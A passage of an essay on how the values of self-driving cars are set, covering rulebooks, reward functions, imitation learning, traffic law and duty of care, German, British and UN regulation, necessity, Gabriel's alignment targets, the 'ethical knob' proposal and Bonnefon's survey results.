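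Even the gap to the car in front involves a value judgement. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the self-driving car behind reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If its designers assume that the car in front can brake no harder than that, a gap of 10 metres is enough. If they assume that it might brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be about 18 metres. The larger gap guards against a rarer event, but it takes up more road and makes other drivers more likely to cut in.

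An explicit order of rules is easy to read. In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Engineers can add a rule at the bottom without disturbing the priorities above it. However, some rules may come from data. If the minimum clearance came from recordings of local drivers, for instance, the number would reflect local habits, though the order would still be legible. *ScenicRules* (2026) adjusts the order too. Its algorithm starts with a default ranking and swaps the priorities of rule groups to match people's judgements of sample paths, so those people help to set the car's priorities.

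Ranking and weighting can both be expressed in one framework. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats a weighted sum as the special case in which all rules have equal rank, and a strict ranking as the opposite case. It gives property safety and animal safety as an example of two rules that designers might leave unranked. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) uses the same framework for planning.

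Uncertainty also makes a strict ranking of rules hard to use. Nearly every pair of paths differs slightly in the chance of a collision, so if the highest rule is to minimise that chance, the lower rules will almost never affect the choice of path. Designers can tell the planner to ignore differences below some threshold, but then they have to decide what difference in risk is small enough to ignore.

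Someone also has to decide which goal takes priority. In *How Driverless Cars Think*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University observe that a car surrounded by speeding drivers might be safer if it also broke the speed limit. Its developers can make it always drive as safely as possible or always obey the law, but not both.

### Training on rewards

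Engineers who use a reward function write only the scoring formula, and the software learns to drive from it, usually in a simulator.

In the partially observed Markov decision process that Roff expects such cars to use, the car's running estimate of its situation is a belief *b*. It assigns a probability to each possible state *s* of the world, such as "a child is behind the parked van". After taking action *a* and receiving a sensor reading *o*, the car updates the belief:

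*b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum on the right gives the probability of each new state *s*′ before the reading. The other factor raises the probability of states that make the reading likely. Suppose the car starts with a 1% belief that a child is about to run out from behind the van, and then a ball rolls into the road. If a ball would appear in 20% of cases with a child and 0.2% of cases without one, the belief rises to about 50%. The car now has a strong reason to slow down, although it has not detected anybody.

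A policy assigns an action to every belief. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If each step lasts one second and γ is 0.9, a collision five seconds away counts only 59% as much as one now. Designers may choose γ to make the computation manageable, but it also affects how much the car will delay its trip now to prevent a later crash. Roff adds that exact solutions are often too hard to compute, so engineers use approximations, which may not find the best policy.

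The belief tells the car how likely the child is, but the reward function determines how likely she has to be before the car slows down. Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms in published reward functions into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed penalty for any collision, so a gentle bump counts the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some researchers vary the penalty according to who or what the car hits. Another formula uses the car's speed *v* at impact:

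*r* = −*x*(*v*² + 0.5)

Under this formula, a crash at 10 metres per second is about four times as bad as one at 5. The designer still has to choose *x*, which determines how bad any crash is compared with arriving late.

Anyone with the code can read the reward function, but it does not show how the trained car will trade off delay against danger. Training may have been too short, the simulator may have contained too few pedestrians who step into the road, or the reward function may encourage driving that nobody wanted, as some published ones do. Engineers have to test the car to find out how it makes the trade-off. To change that, they usually edit the reward or the training scenes, retrain the system and test it again.

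### Imitating human drivers

An imitation system learns to reproduce the paths that human drivers took in recorded scenes. Many such systems are end-to-end, meaning that a neural network (software with millions or billions of internal numbers adjusted during training) turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes EMMA, a research model that takes in camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and produces a series of points for the car to drive through.

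A network can learn from recorded driving how much room to give a cyclist, without anyone specifying the distance. If the recorded drivers usually left one metre, the network will probably learn to leave about a metre, and the designers may not notice. Its priorities come partly from those drivers and partly from whoever selected the recordings. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) drew on 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities across 25 countries. Driving customs differ from place to place, so the share of driving from each place affects what the model learns. Nvidia also had human annotators remove illegal or unsafe driving from a smaller set of clips with written explanations, which required a judgement about what counted as unsafe.

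Designers who dislike the result have no weight to edit. They can change the recordings, but this works poorly if hardly anyone in them drives as the designers want. *SimWAM* (2026) makes this point about imitation in general and adds training on rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes combining imitation with rewards as an emerging direction for large driving models.

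Alpamayo-R1 shows how the combination works. Nvidia trained the model first to predict paths, then on driving scenes paired with written explanations, and finally with rewards to improve both the paths and the explanations. The reward for the path has three weighted terms, which penalise distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerk. The weighted sum has therefore reappeared, but in training rather than in the planner. The collision term is either on or off, so by itself it does not distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car. Nvidia reports that the model responded in 99 milliseconds in road tests.

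Before it produces a path, the model writes a short explanation, for example that it is yielding to a car already in the junction. Nvidia found that after imitation training alone, the explanation sometimes contradicted the path. It therefore gave the model a reward of 1 when the stated behaviour matched the path in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Training with rewards improved consistency by 37%. A match shows that the car did what the text described, but not that it acted for the stated reason, so people can't reliably read the car's priorities from these explanations.

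*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of this kind understand causes in traffic. It compared driving models with the general-purpose models that shared their language components, and found that training for driving had lowered accuracy on causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. A model that misidentifies what caused an event is unlikely to explain its own priorities reliably.

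### Designs in use in 2026

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, while Waymo combines a learned driver with separate checks, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that its software trains on rewards in a simulator, where a second system, the Critic, evaluates the driving. A model that handles images and language helps with unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the model can prompt the car to take another route.

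Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that violate a limit or risk a collision. The Critic looks for faults ranging from unsafe or illegal driving to uncomfortable braking. Waymo's engineers can therefore change the car's priorities by changing the training data, the Critic's standards or the limits in the checking layer. Outsiders cannot determine those priorities from Waymo's two accounts, because neither states how the Critic weighs comfort against safety or how much risk the checking layer allows.

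Waymo argues that a purely end-to-end system is too opaque to trust. It has a commercial interest in that view, as Axios notes, because stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record. Even so, a separate check lets engineers impose a limit without retraining the whole driving model, which matters if they want to rule out some acts whatever the benefits.

### Whether learned software can follow a moral theory

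Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suit "top-down" software, which follows explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly build "bottom-up" neural networks without such rules. If a network cannot use a moral theory, it seems pointless for philosophers to supply one. Keeling calls this the Impossible Deliberation Argument.

He accepts it as a decisive objection to one use of trolley cases. Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take a description of an unavoidable crash and return the acts the car may perform. These algorithms need explicit rules, as well as information about survival chances that a real car is unlikely to have.

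But Keeling's own proposal, that engineers rather than the car should consult the moral account, escapes the objection. It relies on the distinction between a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, a method for choosing what to do. A utilitarian can judge acts by the well-being they produce, yet advise people to act from gratitude and kindness rather than calculation, because they will do more good that way. Similarly, a car can drive well by a moral standard that appears nowhere in its code.

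Suppose the engineers conclude that a passenger's lost minute should never count against a cyclist's risk of serious injury. They could apply that judgement without giving the network any concept of fairness or harm. They could remove recordings of impatient overtaking from the training data, drop the penalty for delay whenever a cyclist is ahead, and test whether the trained car still squeezes past when it is running late.

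This answers the claim that moral theory is irrelevant to learned software, but it doesn't show how to tell whether the software meets the standard in situations nobody has tested. That is harder for some theories than for others. If only the amount of harm matters, engineers can run simulations and count injuries. Keeling's example is a principle from Frances Kamm, on which it may be permissible to kill someone as part of the very event that saves a larger number, but not merely as a means to saving them. A trained car might comply in every test because it had learned to avoid people on pavements, then violate the principle when the person was standing somewhere else.

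Keeling may also concede too much when he presumes that explicit rules don't fit engineering practice. The nuTonomy rulebook dates from the same year as his article, and Waymo now constrains its learned driving software with a layer of explicit limits. Designers could add a moral constraint to such a layer, but the car would have to recognise when it applies. A rule against driving at pedestrians would not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

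## How far traffic law can supply the answer

Traffic law settles many priorities for human drivers, such as who gives way at a junction and how fast a car may pass a school. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, thinks designers of self-driving cars should take their priorities from traffic law too. He sees driving as a social contract that legislatures and courts have worked out over more than a century. In his view, the contract already determines what the car owes other people, and designers only have to translate it into code.

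Gerdes explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the idea grew out of work with Ford, whose corporate policy is always to follow the law. He and Ford engineers wanted to know when, if ever, an automated car may ethically break a traffic rule. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues answer this question in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), and claim there is "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate" to apply their answer.

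### The duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people one could foreseeably harm. It goes further than the specific rules in a traffic code. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that American states adapt, requires drivers to keep to one lane "as nearly as practicable" and to choose a reasonable and prudent speed and following distance. It also requires every driver to take due care to avoid hitting a pedestrian, regardless of its other provisions. Uber's software made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did, but such a duty covers them.

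Courts fill in some of the detail. Under California's jury instructions, ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking. In a 2016 case, a Texas court held that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues draw on such material to propose three rules, in order of priority: keep the duty of care to every road user, avoid harm, and follow the traffic code.

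The proposal makes these rules computable by defining three zones around the car. If somebody enters the outermost zone, the car may have to brake uncomfortably hard. The middle zone marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, given the car's speed, the grip of the road and what other people are reasonably likely to do. The innermost zone covers the car plus a small allowance for sensor error, so the car is about to hit anyone who is about to enter it.

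### A person steps into the road

Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, which drivers may not cross. The planner goes through these options in order and takes the first one available:

1. Avoid her, keep the duty-of-care distance from everyone, including her, and obey the traffic code.
2. Avoid her, keep that distance from everyone else, and obey the code.
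3. Avoid her by breaking the code, but only if the car keeps its distance from everyone else and can then return to obeying the code or reach a safe state.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to soften the impact, still keeping the distance from everyone else.

If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line, goes round the cyclist and returns to its lane. If a vehicle is coming the other way, crossing would bring the car too close to that vehicle's occupants, so the car stays in its lane and brakes, even if it will hit the cyclist. The car may not breach its duty to one person to help another. Gerdes asks why it would be acceptable to avoid a cyclist by swerving into a driver who was obeying the law.

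One possible answer is that the cyclist or pedestrian might die, while the driver might only be bruised. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however severe, so their planner doesn't account for this difference. Gerdes replies that nobody can reliably predict how bad a crash will be, and that people who follow the rules should not have to fear being drawn into someone else's emergency. These are good reasons for a constraint against endangering third parties. But the second reason is a moral one, and D'Amato and colleagues support the constraint by citing the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who borrowed Ronald Dworkin's maxim that rights trump utility.

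Gerdes adds that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it. This sounds fair when a driver has run a red light, but the principles also apply when nobody has done anything wrong. If a tree falls in front of the car, the car may not swerve into a cyclist's path, so its passenger has to take the impact. If crowds push two pedestrians into the car's path from opposite kerbs at the same moment, the principles give no reason to protect one rather than the other. They also apply when the car itself has strayed too close to somebody, and it may then hit her if avoiding her would endanger a third person.

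### German rules on choosing between lives

Germany has dealt with choices between people more directly. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits a car in an unavoidable crash from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

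It is hard to see how designers can reduce the number of injuries without offsetting victims against one another. One answer is that a policy adopted before anybody knows who will be in danger can lower everyone's risk, so it singles out nobody for sacrifice. But the car will eventually apply that policy to particular people, and some of them may be hurt because they were in the smaller group. The commission concluded that no program for a genuine dilemma could be ethically beyond question.

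The German parliament put part of this into law in 2021. Under the amended Road Traffic Act, a car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority among the interests the law protects. If a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. In Lin's case of the eight-year-old girl and the 80-year-old woman, the car may not choose between them by age, even though many survey respondents would spare the child. But the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the provision does not settle whether a car should steer towards one person to avoid two, brake in a straight line as Davnall recommends, or choose at random.

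### The careful driver in Britain and at the United Nations

British law compares the car with a human driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the Act does not demand perfect compliance. The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers (the careful-driver standard).

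The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten principles in June. They would require cars to obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards and minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. The last requirement is relevant to Goodall's example of the car that edges away from trucks and towards small cars, although someone would still have to decide when such a shift becomes disproportionate. The consultation on them closed on 9 September (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the government plans to put the principles before Parliament in 2027.

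Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable one, and that additional requirements would delay cars that might save lives. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Too few cars are operating in Britain to produce statistically reliable results, crash rates differ between types of road, and collision figures become available only after officials have decided whether to authorise a car. The draft therefore describes careful driving mainly as a set of behaviours, and two cars that leave a cyclist different amounts of room could both qualify.

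The United Nations has adopted a similar standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules are expected to take effect in January 2027, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The forum adopted them under two treaties. Countries in the older treaty, from 1958, will accept one another's approvals, but the treaty that the United States, Canada and China use does not require this.

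Under the draft that the forum's experts approved in January, a car must not cause a collision and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers instead submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The general standard is again that the car be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

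Much depends on how manufacturers interpret that standard. In May, Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, according to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One manufacturer might compare its car with a model of a reference driver, and another might test for particular behaviours. The requirement to reduce severity, as quoted, also leaves open whether the car may involve somebody new in a crash if that would make the crash less severe overall. D'Amato and colleagues do answer that question.

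### The position in the United States

In the United States, the states write traffic codes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own compliance. Sidley reports that, as of March 2026, no federal regulation dealt specifically with automated driving. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes an evaluation of how 81 existing standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with automated driving.

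American representatives voted for the UN rules, but the vote does not change American law. Sidley thinks the government almost certainly will not copy the text into its own regulations. An American designer deciding how much room to give a cyclist must therefore rely mainly on state traffic codes and the law of negligence, which requires reasonable care.

### When obeying the rules conflicts with safety

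Obeying the law and driving safely usually go together. In American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, in autumn 2025, although nobody disputed that they should have stopped, and the company recalled its software that December. The case shows that even a clear rule with an obvious purpose helps only if the software recognises the situation and gives the rule enough priority.

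Crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist is a harder case. The British Highway Code allows a driver to cross a solid white line, if the road is clear, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 miles an hour or less, and it advises leaving cyclists at least 1.5 metres. Suppose the cyclist is doing 12 miles an hour and the car has room to leave only one metre if it stays in its lane. Crossing the line would break the law, while squeezing past would only go against the advice. A planner that put legal compliance first and progress second might squeeze past even with the opposite lane empty, which would be worse for the cyclist than crossing the line. The car could avoid both breaking the law and passing too close by waiting behind the cyclist, but only if its designers had ranked clearance above progress.

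D'Amato and colleagues would not let the car cross the line here, because no collision is imminent. But they leave designers some freedom where a rule requires judgement. For example, if a traffic code lets drivers enter the opposite lane to avoid an obstruction, designers may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction.

The same conflict arises for the car surrounded by speeding drivers, which the two Carnegie Mellon philosophers described in Issues in Science and Technology. They think designers could defensibly put safety first, put legality first, or try to balance the two. D'Amato and colleagues say the car should keep to the speed limit, since other drivers' speeding is no legal defence. They also argue that strict compliance preserves human oversight, because legislators who change a rule then know the cars will follow it. In their view, a developer who thinks a rule is pointless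 should raise it with regulators.

That is a good reason for a fleet to accept a small loss of safety or time to obey the law. But it concerns who should have authority over traffic, and one could reasonably think it does not justify every such loss. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that officials consider when automated vehicles might be allowed to depart from traffic rules.

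German law leaves the decision to break a traffic rule to a human. If a car can continue only by breaking one, it must put itself in a state of minimal risk, typically by stopping, and propose possible manoeuvres to a remote supervisor. However, cars can block the road while they wait, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

### Necessity

Necessity is a legal defence for someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. In *People v. Morris*, a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida's jury instructions require that the defendant reasonably believed in a danger that he did not intentionally cause. The danger must have been imminent and threatened significant harm, and the defendant must have had no other reasonable way to avoid it. The harm avoided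 must also outweigh the harm caused.

The legal doctrine of necessity was made for people caught in emergencies, whereas a programmer decides in advance what a car will do. Santoni de Sio (2017) examines how the doctrine might apply to cars programmed for unavoidable crashes. The answer depends partly on a standard legal distinction between justification and excuse. A justified act was right in the circumstances, while an excused act was wrong, but the person was under so much pressure that blame would be unfair. Such an excuse is hard to apply to a programmer who has months to think.

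The defence of justification carries over more easily to self-driving cars. If it is right to cross an empty lane to avoid a pedestrian, it seems acceptable to program a car to do so in the same circumstances. D'Amato and colleagues in effect write the conditions of the defence into their software. The car may break the traffic code only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the code would cause greater harm, and breaking it would not endanger anyone else.

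The company might still fail the requirement that there was no reasonable alternative, because a court could ask why the designers had not made the car approach more slowly. It might also lose the defence if the car helped to create the danger. D'Amato and colleagues accept this, but point out that it would be perverse for the car to obey the traffic code and hit somebody just because the danger was its own fault.

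But English law generally prohibits killing one person to save others. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murdering a cabin boy they ate to survive, and held that necessity was no defence. The Court of Appeal made an exception in 2000, when it allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins in an operation that would kill the weaker twin, because both would die without it. Still, a company that programmed its cars to hit a bystander whenever this would save two pedestrians would have little reason to expect a necessity defence to succeed.

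D'Amato and colleagues add a good deal to the law, as cases involving lesser harms show. Suppose the car can avoid killing a pedestrian only by scraping the side of an oncoming van, which would probably damage the van and might bruise its driver. Under Florida's conditions, a jury could well find that the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues prohibit the manoeuvre because they deliberately adopt a strict interpretation, under which the car may never breach its duty to one person to benefit another. The legal materials are compatible with either policy, so choosing between them requires a view about when it is acceptable to put one person at risk to save another.

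### How much risk is reasonable

Gerdes argues in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that society has already answered the question "How safe is safe enough?" through the duties it places on human drivers. He grants that engineers have to translate "reasonable" into technical terms, and that his model leaves developers some freedom in how they do it.

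The duty-of-care distance that designers set from oncoming traffic can decide whether someone is hit. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian steps out, and an oncoming car at the same speed is 100 metres away. Going round her and returning to the lane takes three seconds, during which the two cars together cover about 83 metres, leaving a gap of 17. The car may go round her if the designers have set the distance at 10 metres, but if they have set it at 25, it must stay in its lane and may hit her. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious distance can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres, but traffic codes rarely specify what the distance should be.

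American negligence law has a famous formula for reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. At the crossing with a poor view, slowing down took two seconds and reduced the chance of a death by one in a billion. By Hand's formula, failing to slow down is negligent if a life is worth more than two billion seconds of other people's time, or about 63 years. The formula has the same structure as an expected-utility calculation and needs the same kind of input. Courts do not publish how many minutes of delay a life is worth, and under many jury instructions jurors consider only what a reasonably careful person would have done.

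A jury also considers one driver on one occasion, usually after a crash. The designer has to choose the car's speed for every such crossing in advance, and may not learn for years whether a court thinks the choice was reasonable.

### The values already in the law

The law contains views about value and right action. German law ranks human life above property, and speed limits allow some danger in exchange for shorter journeys. The law also often distinguishes harming people from failing to help them, much as Foot does. American common law generally does not require people to rescue strangers. But a car may be able to protect other road users by exposing its own passengers to a small risk. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) discusses this problem. A driver who brakes and leaves the skidding motorcyclist alone has probably done all that the law requires, but it does not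 follow that a car should never accept a small risk to its passengers to prevent a much larger one to somebody else.

D'Amato and colleagues think the only ethical requirement is to observe the duties the law defines, at least on their version of the social contract. This seems too strong. Legislatures wrote most traffic rules for people with human reflexes and attention, and a rule that is sensible for a tired commuter may be too lax for a machine that can look in every direction at once. The rules also differ between places, and it would be odd if a car's moral obligations to a cyclist changed at a state border only because the legislatures had chosen different numbers.

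The better reason to follow the law is that it gives designers a public answer to many questions on which people disagree. In those cases, they can let the legislature decide what is valuable. But they still need their own view of what matters when they interpret "reasonable", when rules conflict, or when every available manoeuvre is lawful but each puts a different person at risk.

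## Whose values the car should follow, and who sets them

Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a 600-metre street lined with parked cars, where the speed limit is 40 kilometres an hour. It can drive at 40, or slow to 30 and add 18 seconds to the trip. If a child runs out just far enough ahead that a car braking hard from 30 would stop in time, a car braking equally hard from 40 will hit her at about 26 kilometres an hour.

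The passenger is late for a train and would like the taxi to drive at 40. The taxi's owner could fit in more trips at that speed, but would probably face fewer injury claims at 30. The software may come from another company, which worries that one injured child would put people off every car it supplies. The child's parents would choose 30, but the driver stuck behind the taxi would prefer 40. The public pays for ambulances but loses time when traffic is slow. People also change roles, since the passenger becomes a pedestrian when he gets out.

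*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals or values, has tended to assume that one person directs one system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. Developers of self-driving cars can hardly consider only the user, because many of the people a car endangers are outside it.

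### What a car could be aligned with

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He is writing about AI in general, but a self-driving car would also behave differently depending on which of these it followed.

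A car aligned with instructions would do exactly what its passenger told it to. If the passenger said "get me to the station as fast as possible", the car would drive past the parked cars at top speed. Gabriel illustrates this danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold.

A car aligned with expressed intentions would understand that the passenger meant "as fast as you safely can". But some passengers do want the car to tailgate, and Gabriel notes that people can intend harmful things. Nobody can form and express an intention in the half-second after a child appears, and Gabriel also thinks fast systems will need to make sound decisions without waiting for directions.

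Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows. A car could learn them from the way its owner drives, but Gabriel gives several reasons for caution. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, so an owner who passes cyclists with a metre to spare may be impatient or bad at judging distances. Ordinary driving also reveals little about what people want in emergencies. Some preferences are malicious, and others come from getting used to bad treatment. Cyclists who have stopped expecting more than half a metre may no longer complain about it, but their silence doesn't justify a car leaving them so little.

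The car could perhaps do what the passenger would want if he were rational and fully informed. This would help if he wanted to go at 40 only because he didn't know how much harder it is to stop at that speed. But Gabriel, following David Hume, points out that full information is compatible with any goal. A passenger who knows the exact risk to the child and still prefers to save 18 seconds has made no factual mistake.

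Aligning the car with interests means having it do what is objectively good for people. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about this than about which goals are rational, since most count health and security as part of a good life. A car that served its passenger's interests would refuse to speed if he was drunk and demanded it. But it might still put the child at risk if the passenger was well protected. A car that serves everyone's interests needs a way to trade them off, and someone has to decide whose interests count. Gabriel mentions animals and future people, who become relevant when a car brakes for a deer or chooses a less polluting route.

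Gabriel favours the last target, values, which means the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. One advantage is that moral principles can still let people direct the system. The passenger might choose the destination and how smooth the ride is, within limits that protect everybody else. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. This is harder to apply to traffic, because every car journey puts somebody at a little risk and society has to decide how much is acceptable.

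### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people could accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than try to find the correct moral theory and build cars that follow it. Each of the leading Western theories has implausible implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even somebody who found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, because, as the political philosopher John Rawls argued, reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building the theory into powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it.

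This gives a designer who is sure of her moral theory, such as a convinced utilitarian, a reason not to program a million cars with it, even if she could.

Gabriel suggests three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. A religious believer may think that life is sacred, and an atheist may want to prevent suffering, but both can accept that a car should not put people in serious danger for its passenger's convenience.

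Agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about what it requires. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and avoiding harm, but that people interpreted these principles in substantially different ways. In the street with the parked cars, everyone might agree that safety comes first and still argue about the 18 seconds. Gabriel also thinks that advanced AI may need global principles, partly because the technology may be hard to adapt to each country. This seems less of a problem for cars, which already have to follow different traffic codes in different places.

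In Rawls's veil of ignorance thought experiment, people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, would probably rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Someone who did not know whether she would be the passenger or the child would have no reason to favour passengers as such. But she would still have to decide whether to minimise total injuries or protect whoever faces the greatest danger. Also, nobody has agreed to anything behind the veil, so whoever runs the thought experiment has to judge what people would choose.

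Social choice instead combines the views people hold. A system could in principle collect everyone's preferences continuously and act on the total, but Gabriel sees serious obstacles. Individual preferences are often inconsistent, and theorists have proved that any rule for combining people's rankings violates some mild, reasonable condition. He is more hopeful about voting and public discussion, which can make a principle legitimate because people have actually endorsed it, rather than merely having good reasons to.

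Gabriel says that the approaches can be combined, which looks sensible for cars. Shared morality could supply a few firm limits, such as a ban on endangering people for fun. The veil of ignorance could expose a proposal that favours one group of road users. A city council could then vote on whether cars should slow to 30 beside parked cars, since neither human rights nor the veil will determine the exact speed.

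### An ethical knob

Designers could let each passenger choose, instead of looking for principles that everyone can accept. Jason Millar, who described the tunnel problem, favours this for hard cases. He argued in 2015 that technology can act as a moral proxy, making a moral choice for someone, and that designers should make reasonable efforts to leave such choices to users.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe a control that would let passengers choose whose lives the car prioritises. The simplest version has three settings. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers at other people's expense. In impartial mode, all lives count equally and the car minimises the number of deaths. A passenger could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when she has a child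 on board.

Since real crashes involve probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version. Let *x* be the weight of the passenger's life and 1 − *x* the weight of a pedestrian's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and going straight would kill the pedestrian with probability *q*, the car swerves when

*x* × *p* < (1 − *x*) × *q*

If the passenger sets *x* to 0.6, his life counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. When *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.9, swerving scores 0.30 and going straight scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If *q* falls to 0.7, going straight scores 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. With *x* at 0.99, the car would take a course certain to kill the pedestrian rather than expose its passenger to a 2% chance of death.

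Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow such extreme settings. For milder ones, they expect insurers to charge higher premiums to passengers who favour themselves. This would discourage some selfishness, but it would also let richer passengers pay for extra safety that puts pedestrians at greater risk.

They see two main advantages in the knob. People may be more willing to use a car that reflects their own convictions. The person choosing would also be the one whose life was at stake, so the legal defence of necessity might protect him where it would not protect a programmer.

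Respect for the passenger's autonomy supports only part of this proposal. In Millar's comparison with end-of-life care, the patient is deciding about his own life, whereas a passenger who turns the knob towards egoism is also deciding about the life of a pedestrian, who has no control over the setting. The comparison works much better for a passenger who wants to accept more risk than the standard setting requires. One could therefore let people turn the knob only towards altruism, although a parent should perhaps not be free to do this with a child in the car.

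The knob would also leave designers with some moral decisions. If a car has to choose between several pedestrians and one bystander, and the passenger is in no danger, the setting makes no difference. Contissa and colleagues have the car minimise deaths in this case. Their car also needs a default for ties, and someone has to decide how far the knob can turn.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

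Bonnefon and colleagues give some evidence of how passengers might use such a choice. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with samples totaling 1,928 people. They recruited U.S. residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. In each survey, they excluded participants who failed a simple attention check, typically about 10%.

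| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each type of car, if you imagine riding with a family member? | Median of 50 for a car that protects passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
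| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 33 for buying it |
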